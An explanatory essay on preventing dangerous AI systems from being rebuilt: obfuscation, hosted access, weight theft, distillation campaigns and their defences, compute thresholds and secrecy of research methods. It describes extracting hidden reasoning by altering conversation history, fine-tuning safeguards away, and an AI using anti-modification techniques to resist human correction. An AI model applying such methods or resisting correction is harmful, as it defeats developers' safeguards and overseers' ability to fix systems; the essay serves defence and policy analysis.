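# Reimplementation security: preventing dangerous AI systems from being cheaply rebuilt

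## What is reimplementation security, and what did ARCHES propose?

Reimplementation security is the problem of stopping people from copying, rebuilding or altering an AI system in ways that make it unsafe. Critch and Krueger (2020) named the problem in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, where they listed it as number 28 of 29 research directions that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI.

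A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. During training, a computer runs the model on a great many examples and adjusts the weights a little each time to improve the outputs. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computation. Anyone who then holds the weights can run the model and can also change it, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples and takes a small fraction of the original computation.

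Most developers add safeguards, meaning training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. How long these safeguards last depends partly on how the developer shares the model. With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's computers and users send requests over the internet, which is called hosted access. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and fine-tune the safeguards away. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that safety work loses much of its value if the developer shares the system in a form that lets others undo that work.

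### Direction 28

Critch and Krueger describe the use of AI as delegation and sort their research directions by how many human parties and how many AI systems are involved. In single/single delegation, one person or well-coordinated institution relies on one AI system. In multi/multi delegation, many people or institutions rely on many AI systems. They expect single/single delegation to turn into multi/multi delegation quickly, because the creators of a powerful system can make money by selling copies and rival research groups will want to reproduce what it can do.

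Direction 28, in the multi/multi part of the report, aims to prevent individual stakeholders from "modifying or otherwise reimplementing" individual AI systems where the change would endanger the safety or ethics of the systems' overall interaction. The definition therefore covers tampering with an existing system as well as building a new one, but not harmless copying. Critch and Krueger compare this to a company whose employee can make large payments from its account. The employer hopes that no outsider can corrupt the employee's judgement by drugging them, and some employers run drug tests for this reason.

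Critch and Krueger worry most about AI systems they call prepotent. An AI system is prepotent if its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, farming and industry included, and humans could not then stop or reverse the transformation, even if they all agreed to. A system could meet this definition without matching humans at everything. Critch and Krueger name three abilities that might each be enough: doing science and engineering better than the world's experts combined, copying itself faster than people can respond, and manipulating whole nations. They argue that an unstoppable change to the planet would probably be fatal to humanity unless someone had taken great care to make it survivable, because humans can live only within a narrow range of physical conditions. They call a prepotent system that humanity could not survive "misaligned prepotent AI".

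ARCHES proposes three measures. First, before sharing any system that someone could alter or scale up into a public danger, its developer should probably obfuscate the code, with an effort in proportion to the risk. Second, where a developer has large numbers of engineers working on a near-prepotent system, protocols could let them run experiments and make changes without read access to the full source code. Third, access to hardware powerful enough to reverse-engineer the software of near-prepotent systems should be closely monitored and, in many cases, restricted. ARCHES suggests using software that detects intruders for cloud computing, and adapting the tools that companies already use to forecast supply-chain demand for large private installations.

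Critch and Krueger link these measures, as a group, to five ways a misaligned prepotent system might come into use. Careless developers could cause the first four. First, several groups might produce the system together with nobody in charge, as when one group publishes an algorithm that supplies the ability another group's system lacked. Second, a team might not notice that its system is prepotent. Third, it might not notice that the system is misaligned. Fourth, the system might be released against the team's wishes, through an accident or a theft. Fifth, developers might deploy it deliberately, either because they are malicious and hope to threaten an enemy or because they are indifferent to the consequences.

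The measures have different targets, though they do not match these risks one to one. Obfuscation and hardware limits work against all outsiders, whether careless or hostile. Restricting what code staff can read mainly lowers the chance of an unauthorised release, because employees cannot leak code they have never been able to open, or lose it to a hacker.

ARCHES notes possible side effects for every research direction, and those it gives for this one are serious. A powerful AI system that resists correction could use the same techniques to keep all humans from repairing its code. AI-based malware might likewise make it extremely hard to restore an infected machine to a clean state. Whatever makes a system hard to modify also makes it hard to fix, so the developer has to keep some means of access, which an attacker may find.

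### Obfuscation and its limits

Program obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it still runs but nobody can understand how it works. Critch and Krueger suggested it for the first two measures. They wrote that finding techniques that suit machine-learning systems and don't slow them down much "would be a good start".

Cryptographers had known since 2001 that the ideal version is impossible in general. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, set three conditions for an obfuscator O. The rewritten program O(P) must compute the same function as the original program P. Its size and running time may grow, but at most polynomially. And it must behave as a "virtual black box": whatever an attacker can efficiently work out from the code of O(P), someone could also work out by feeding inputs to P and reading the outputs. In symbols, for every efficient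 attacker A there must be an efficient simulator S such that

|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P(1^|P|) = 1]| ≤ α(|P|)

where S knows only the length of P and can query it, and α is a quantity that shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial.

Their proof uses self-reference to construct functions for which no obfuscator can meet the third condition. Suppose a program holds two long secret strings, a and b. Its first mode returns b if the input is a, and zero otherwise. Its second mode takes another program as input, runs it on a, and returns 1 if the result is b. Anyone who has the code, however scrambled, can feed the first mode to the second and get a 1. Someone who can only send queries would have to guess a, and so cannot tell this program from one whose first mode always returns zero. The code therefore lets its holder learn something that queries do not reveal. Barak and colleagues extended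 the result to obfuscators with unlimited computing time and, under standard cryptographic assumptions, to very simple circuits.

Their functions are contrived, as they acknowledge, and the proof does not show that any particular neural network is impossible to obfuscate. Of the weaker goals they left open, the most fruitful has been indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees only that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. This is much weaker than a guarantee that a developer's weights stay hidden.

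Even the weaker goal took almost two decades to reach. According to Communications of the ACM's *Better Security Through Obfuscation*, a first candidate appeared in 2013, and researchers proposed and broke further schemes until 2020. That year, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published a construction whose security follows from four mathematical assumptions that they consider well founded. The difficulty since then has been the computing resources required. In a 2016 test, an earlier and now insecure method needed more than 10 gigabytes of memory and three minutes to run a function with an 80-bit input that returns zero for every input except one. Sahai told Communications of the ACM that the overhead of the 2020 construction was too high even to estimate. Barak was more hopeful, noting that other cryptographic tools were almost as inefficient at first and later improved by some 20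 orders of magnitude.

Recent work has made progress but is still far from being able to obfuscate a neural network. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, found a way to make one step of the process at least 2^118 times faster by their own estimate. Another step still accounts for most of the computation, and their June 2026 revision still describes the technique as "far from practical". The 2026 roadmap for *Machina iO*, a project of the Ethereum Foundation research group PSE, set the goal of obfuscating programs that take 64 or more bits of input. A thousand-word request to a language model contains tens of thousands of bits, and the program that answers it has billions of weights. The foundations of the newer schemes are also unsettled. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) observed that every current candidate built on lattices, the kind of mathematics that cryptographers hope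 will withstand quantum computers, relies on new assumptions, many of which are known to be false.

Other cryptographic methods are more developed but still too slow. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so in principle the weights could stay encrypted while the model runs. *CryptoTensors* (2025) notes that this technique handles some of the operations language models depend on poorly and is hard to scale to large models. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) says such methods take orders of magnitude more computation than running a model normally.

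Researchers have therefore tried disguising weights in ways that need less computation, but these disguises tend to break. Yang and colleagues recovered original weights from TaylorMLP, a scheme that publishes a transformed version of a model's weights which gives the right answers but runs up to eight times more slowly. Other schemes protect models on a user's own device by keeping a secret in a secure part of the chip and giving the main processor only masked weights. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found a weakness common to several prominent schemes of this kind and used it to build close copies of the protected models, the largest of which had only 1.5 billion weights. They then designed a stronger mask, which on average limited the copies to the accuracy a copier could reach from the model's answers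 alone, although they tested it only against their own attack.

Even a perfect virtual black box would let an attacker learn anything that can be learned by asking questions. That is almost nothing for a program that checks passwords, but a great deal for a language model, whose answers must stay readable to be useful and can therefore be used to train another model. This is called distillation, and Yang and colleagues note that an attacker with enough time could apply it to any model released in obfuscated form. Obfuscation could still protect the exact weights and make fine-tuning harder, but it cannot keep the model's abilities from spreading.

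### Locked models and hosted access

Locking is more modest than obfuscation. Some locking methods train a model to perform well only when the user supplies a secret key, which can be stored in trusted hardware. Shevlane lists this among several techniques for models that run on users' own machines, alongside one that makes a model so sensitive to changes in its weights that fine-tuning ruins it. A lock restricts who can use the model and is also meant to resist fine-tuning, but authorised users still see the model's answers and could use them to train another model, a process called distillation. In *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI*, a survey of image and video models, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) class locking as a restriction on access and treat distillation as a separate threat that needs its own defences. They also find a shortage of protections built into the models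 themselves.

Shevlane considered all local protection "an uphill struggle" and preferred to keep the model off the user's machine. His approach, which he called structured access, combines controls on use (who may use the system, and for what) with controls that stop users from modifying or reproducing the system to get around those limits. He reasoned that a model is both information, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool, which they can apply to a task. A hosted service lets people use the tool without giving them the information.

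He thinks withholding part of the information is a poor substitute, because users then know either too little to run the system or enough to do anything with it. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they were concerned that its replies were often offensive, but users could find a replacement online.

A developer that hosts a model instead of releasing it for download can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous, and cap the number of queries to slow down distillation. Shevlane's main example was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which approved customers used through a web page or a programming interface. Hosting can also preserve some of the benefits of openness. A developer could vet fine-tuning and carry it out for a customer, or run an outside researcher's analysis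 on the model and send back only the results.

The drawback of hosting is that developers decide who may use the technology and for what, often with a commercial interest in the decision. Shevlane replied that open release gives each user the freedom to use a system but no say in how others use it, and that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. This reply depends on institutions that hosting alone does not create.

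Hosting also keeps the weights in one place, where they are worth stealing, and it does not protect models whose weights are already public. A system can be rebuilt in four ways. A thief can take the weights from the developer's computers. A customer can query a closed model many times and train a copy on the answers. A rival can learn the methods behind a model and train a new one from scratch. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can download them and fine-tune the model into one the developer would not have released.

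## Can a closed model be kept from being stolen or copied?

A thief who takes a model's weights avoids almost all the cost of building it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The weights also carry the benefit of the training data and of every improvement the developer made to its methods. To run the model, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, or the layout of its network, which the structure of the weights may reveal. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The thief can then use the model without monitoring and remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it.

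### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 people, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 ways an attacker could gain access to a model's weights. Many would work against any company, such as exploiting outdated software, tricking an employee into giving up a password, or finding a second copy of the weights on a less secure machine. Others involve bribery, equipment tampered with before delivery, or an armed break-in. Some are cheap; for example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

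RAND defined five levels of "operational capacity" for attackers. The first covers amateurs, the second professional hackers looking for easy targets, and the third criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. The fourth covers ordinary operations by the most capable states, and the fifth covers the few operations those states give top priority. For each level, experts then rated from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation using each attack method would be to succeed against an average technology company.

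The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these capacities. A developer at SL3 should be able to stop criminal gangs and insiders but not a determined state. RAND generally placed each protective measure at the lowest level where the attack it counters becomes feasible. Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably infeasible for the three weaker kinds of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two stronger kinds.

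The scores summarise expert opinion, not measurements. The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers and ordinary hacking, but disagreed much more about states and about unusual methods such as reading secrets from a machine's electrical emissions. RAND thinks its assessments may well underestimate attackers, because most advanced intruders go undetected for years and governments keep secret many of the attacks they discover. It concluded in 2024 that adequate security would take investment well beyond what developers seemed likely to make.

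SL5 in particular takes years to prepare for. The first version of an SL5 standard, published in May 2026, focuses on what a developer cannot add quickly: secure buildings, suitable hardware and an organisation with the necessary skills. Developers would have to start on these immediately to keep SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Some requirements approximate abilities that only governments have, so companies may not be able to reach SL5 alone.

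Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as having "systemic risk", to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. By default, this class includes any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations. The Act does not tie "adequate" to any of RAND's security levels.

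RAND knew of one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models were Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and one from the French developer Mistral in early 2024. Meta had given LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and an employee of one of Mistral's early customers passed on the other model, so neither leak required a break-in. These cases are weak evidence of how well a developer's own computers would withstand an attack by a state, and a successful theft of that kind might not become public for years.

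### Limits on outgoing data

The size of the weights gives defenders an advantage. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while its answers to customers are short pieces of text. A developer can therefore limit how much data leaves the computers that hold the weights.

Suppose the weights take up one terabyte. At 10 megabytes a second, a thief could send them out in about 28 hours. At 100 kilobytes a second, the transfer would take about 116 days, which would give the developer far longer to notice it.

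Such a limit need not disrupt service to customers. A thousand-word answer takes up about 6 kilobytes, so a service that sends out 10 million of them a day needs only about 700 kilobytes a second. A thief who used that entire allowance would need 17 days to copy the weights, and customers would receive no answers during that time. Images and video take up much more space, though, and a thief can shrink the weights before sending them. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the 116 days to 29, usually with some loss of quality.

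A limit on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from walking out with the weights on a storage device. RAND therefore recommends restricting how staff and software can read the weights. Few uses of a model require unrestricted access to all its weights, so the developer can route most work through interfaces that make the weights hard to copy. The architecture is much harder to protect, since many engineers need to know it and one of them could leave with it memorized.

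Someone who breaks into a hosted service has stolen much less than someone who takes the weights, because the developer's filters still apply and the intruder loses access once the developer closes the account. Until then, though, the intruder can distil the model by training another model on its outputs. RAND includes distillation among its 38 attack methods.

### How distillation works

A developer who wants to distil a model starts by writing a large number of questions or tasks in the area of interest, such as programming. The developer sends these to the stronger model, known as the teacher, and collects the answers. The next step is to throw out the bad ones, for instance by running the teacher's code to see whether it works. The developer then fine-tunes another model, the student, to produce the answers that remain. For a question x and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens y₁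 to yₙ, training adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p_θ is the probability that the student gives to each token of the answer, given the question and the tokens before it. The sum is large when the student considers the teacher's answer unlikely, and it shrinks as the student comes to write like the teacher.

Many developers follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. The teacher can also invent tasks or grade the attempts.

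Developers regularly distil their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms of use. The main safety concern is that the student can gain the teacher's ability without its safeguards, because a distiller chooses examples in which the teacher performs a task well and has no reason to include its refusals. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that developers have released distilled models without safeguards to match their abilities. It accused the Chinese developer Zhipu, also called Z.AI, of distilling the hacking abilities of leading American models.

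### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gave the first detailed figures. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. The companies mainly wanted Claude's abilities in reasoning, programming and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

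Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. The three campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers.

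A later campaign targeted models' hidden reasoning. Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and many developers hide the full text from customers or show only a summary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, reports that a group had been extracting this reasoning since at least the first week of July. The group manipulated conversations so that the model itself reproduced the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases. OpenAI linked a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for this, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) pointed out.

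Hidden reasoning is valuable because it shows a student model how to reach an answer. Anthropic tested this by training student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by the journalist 许 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore makes the copy worse, but a student trained on summaries can still do well.

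### Defences against distillation

Detecting distillation depends on finding patterns across many requests. A single request for careful data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts look suspicious. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to find such patterns and shares what it learns with other developers, cloud companies and governments. It has also tightened its checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups, which distillers had often used to gain access.

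Other defences protect the reasoning itself. A customer's software usually stores the conversation and sends all of it back with each new message. This record includes Claude's reasoning, encrypted so that the customer cannot read it. Distillers found that they could get the model to reveal the reasoning by altering the earlier conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company's service now checks that the reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the service returns an error or, if the customer has chosen this option, drops the reasoning and continues. The check covers every account on Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On four earlier models, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026. On some models, a separate check stops banned distillers from continuing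 the same conversations under a new account.

OpenAI has taken similar steps. It drops the reasoning that follows any message a customer has edited, and it scans the commands the model sends to outside tools for leaked reasoning. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier messages succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*).

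Anthropic announced in October that its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent, and called this early evidence. The figure is the reduction in reasoning tokens that distillers extracted, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). It does not measure how much worse the resulting copies are. A distiller with a tenth of the data may lose much less than nine tenths of the benefit, especially if the remaining examples are good.

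Hiding the reasoning may achieve less than these numbers suggest. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences that look effective right after distillation fail once the copier trains the student further. It also found that the output closed models openly return can be enough to match the gains from full hidden reasoning.

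The defences also burden honest customers. Some developers have to rewrite software that edits earlier messages, often to shorten a long conversation. 许 gives a false-alarm rate below 0.1% for the classifiers that block extraction attempts. At 0.1%, a hypothetical service with 10 million legitimate requests a day would wrongly block 10,000 of them. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise AI agents, since it is often the first sign that an agent has gone off course. If only the developer can read an agent's reasoning, the agent may do damage before its user notices, so hiding the reasoning to prevent copying makes agents harder to supervise.

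Distillers pay for what they use, so Anthropic gave up what it called meaningful revenue by turning them away. A developer that ignores the problem keeps that money. Distillers can also switch to whichever strong model has the weakest protection, which limits what one careful company can achieve.

The law may not help much. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that a model's ordinary answers are hard to treat as trade secrets, because anyone with an account can get them. A developer would have a better case over material it keeps from customers, such as the model's full reasoning. Encrypting that reasoning might therefore strengthen the developer's legal position even if distillers get around the encryption.

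### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

Three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the strongest accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development, not a supplement to it. They advised American developers to look for suspicious use, share information and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering answers could harm a legitimate customer who was suspected by mistake and couldn't tell that the answers were worse.

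In February, Anthropic itself claimed more cautiously that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on what they take from American models. Anthropic also has an interest in the question, because it competes with these companies and supports American limits on chip exports to China.

Many of the models that the agencies say DeepSeek copied came out too late to explain the original R1, whose performance first drew the world's attention. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available by then, but Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, the two Gemini 2.5 previews that spring, Claude Sonnet 4 in May and Grok 4 in July. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 followed in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, after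 the period the agencies gave. DeepSeek updated V3 and R1 during 2025, so the newer American models could have contributed to later versions.

The list for Moonshot has a different weakness. It includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model, so that entry isn't evidence that Moonshot got around a closed model's protections. Other entries are more plausible evidence of copying. For example, the agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi-K2 on data from GPT-4o, which had been available for over a year when Kimi-K2 came out in July 2025.

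DeepSeek has denied part of the accusation. Its researchers told the referees of their R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but they accepted that the web pages used to train the underlying model could have contained text written by other AI systems. This is DeepSeek's own account, and it does not cover later models or the other five companies.

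In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert questions how much the volume of distillation data can show. Training on a teacher model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict, and working out how to use those answers is a research problem. He expects that Chinese developers are making their own advances on it. Volume can also understate distillation's effect. A few billion tokens from American models would be a tiny share of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek reported training V3, but a small set of well-chosen examples can have a large effect at the end of training.

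The best test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data, but only the accused companies can do that. The public evidence makes a good case that several of them distilled American models on a large scale, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that this can noticeably improve a student model's programming. Neither establishes that distillation is the main source of their progress. A distiller still needs a strong model to start from, a large supply of chips, and researchers who know how to train with the collected data.

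## Does keeping research methods secret slow others down?

A rival can still train its own model without stealing or distilling one, and this becomes cheaper every year as researchers find better methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (RAND researchers Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation needed for a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. It calls the techniques and know-how behind such gains "algorithmic insights".

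### The falling cost of training

If a training run costs C₀ today, the same result will cost this much after t months:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8)

A $100 million run would therefore cost $12.5 million after two years and about $1.6 million after four. Cheaper chips reduce the cost further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year, which would lower the two-year cost to about $7.4 million.

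Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a faster, sixfold gain each year. At that rate, the $100 million run would cost about $2.8 million after two years and $77,000 after four. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks, and then separated the effect of better methods from the effect of more computation:

C = k log F + b

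Here C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six. This estimate is rough, since one Llama family implied a factor of 4 and another a factor of 20, and the full range of uncertainty ran from 1 (no gain) to 50.

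The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The eight-month figure is based on how well models predict text and uses data ending in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. Ho and colleagues' benchmarks capture that later training, but scores can also rise because developers tune models to the tests or test questions leak into the training data. The rate of progress also depends on the task. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computation needed to match a well-known image classifier from 2012 had halved only every 16 months.

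Some methods also help large models more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the design it replaced. The older design needed about 6 times as much computation as the transformer at a scale of 10^15 operations and 28 times as much at 10^17. The experimenters projected that it would need 91 times as much at the scale of the first transformers. Someone rebuilding a model on a small budget may therefore save less than the average savings.

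All these figures leave out the research that comes before the final run. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final run for V3, but analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Only developers who know the better methods get the savings.

### Compute thresholds

ARCHES proposes monitoring powerful hardware, but this becomes less effective as training requires less computation. If regulators watch only for training runs above a fixed size, they will miss more models of a given ability each year. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, uses a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model.

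Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, said that some of these models had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Claude 3.7 Sonnet also took fewer than 10^26 operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note from Anthropic that Willison (2025) published in March 2025.

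Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations for large developers. This would help for a while. If the computation needed for a given model halves every eight months, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 27 months. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, that will happen in about 15 months. A lower threshold also covers more companies. The technology investor David Sacks objected that a draft federal bill with a 10^25 threshold would eventually cover start-ups far from the frontier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). McCandlish would prefer that regulators also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

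Kaplan's figures also matter for international agreements. A proposal called Plan A would make algorithmic progress public, on the reasoning that inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit it. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN worried that unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough, or already are. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had described most of its models, and that the largest probably took more computation. He guessed that matching Claude Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 operations, even with the methods of 2026. If he is right, monitoring can still work for the most capable models, though for a shorter time than its designers hoped.

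Inspectors would also have to look well beyond the leading laboratories. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's total.

### What happened with GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but released only a version less than a tenth of that size. It was concerned that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

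By then others had built similar models. Researchers at the University of Washington had trained Grover, a model of similar size that wrote and detected fake news. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, released a replica of GPT-2 that they said had cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. OpenAI had withheld its training data and training code, but its paper described the design well enough for others to reproduce it.

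The delay therefore lasted about six months. OpenAI used the time to study misuse and detection with outside partners, and in November it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This doesn't show that the delay prevented misuse, since GPT-2 may not have been good enough to be worth misusing.

A model as capable as GPT-2 now costs very little to train. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reproduced GPT-2 for $672 by running his program llm.c for 24 hours on one machine with eight Nvidia chips. By early 2026 his later project, nanochat, could match GPT-2 in about three hours for $73. Karpathy put the original cost at about $43,000, so the price had fallen nearly 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. That is slower than either estimate above, even though it includes savings from cheaper chips. One possible reason is that many new methods improve small models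 less.

### Should researchers publish their methods?

The GPT-2 release started an argument over when AI researchers should hold back their results. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked whether publishing a piece of research helps people who would misuse it more than people trying to prevent misuse. They argued that this depends on whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, and whether a fix exists and can spread quickly.

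Computer security researchers have long disclosed software flaws so that the maker can write a patch and send it to every affected machine. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming that the same holds for AI. Much of the harm from AI would come through people and institutions, which are slow to change. For example, no patch can stop a whole population from believing forged text.

In *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and research groups, made six recommendations. The paper asks researchers to disclose more about their work's possible effects and to make discussing those effects normal. It asks research leaders to review the effects earlier in a project and praise staff who identify harms. It also asks conferences and journals to consider possible effects in peer review and set up a separate process for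 risky papers. These steps would make researchers think about harm sooner, but they have little effect on a company that never submits its best methods to a journal.

Publishing methods lets others repeat the work and find mistakes, and safety researchers outside the large companies need to know how the systems they study were made. Some methods also make models both safer and more useful, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that anyone who had obtained this method before publication could have greatly improved the usability and alignment of every language model they trained. Keeping it secret would have denied rivals a commercial advantage but also left their models less well aligned.

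Even a little openness can help outsiders notice a change. In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure of how well 13 of its models predicted text after the first stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, showed that this measure had been improving about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. They could not have done this analysis without OpenAI's figures.

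Such disclosures are rare because developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that revealing Anthropic's would hurt the company competitively. Anthropic still didn't say which new algorithms its models use or how much each contributes, as 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) pointed out. DeepSeek, by contrast, has described many of its methods in detailed technical reports. One company's secrecy slows others less when a competitor publishes methods that are just as good.

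### How methods leak

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied what a company would need to do to keep a method secret. They collected judgements from 20 experts, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and interviewed eight people at greater length. The experts rated which attacks each of RAND's five classes of attacker could carry out and how well various defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find where their draft security levels were too weak or too strict. Most of the experts specialised in security and only one in AI research, so the study is a better guide to how methods leak than to how secrecy hinders the people doing the research.

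One list of 44 attacks takes 38 from RAND's earlier work on model weights. The six new ones include drawing information out of staff in conversation, learning it from former employees, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. These attacks matter because a research method can take very little information to describe. A thief needs to move terabytes to steal a leading model's weights, but could learn the central idea of the transformer from an overheard phone call.

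Limits on outgoing data do little to stop this, and many leaks don't involve an attack on a computer. The experts were most concerned about people, including employees who accidentally say too much at a conference or a party. They thought even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems. Methods also spread through the tools that staff use to message each other. Security testers got into Anthropic's Slack through flaws in other companies' products, according to *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

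Releasing a product can reveal some of the methods behind it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reproduce. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and hid the model's full reasoning. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. How much R1 relied on OpenAI's outputs is disputed, but o1 had already shown competitors that the approach worked.

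### What secrecy costs

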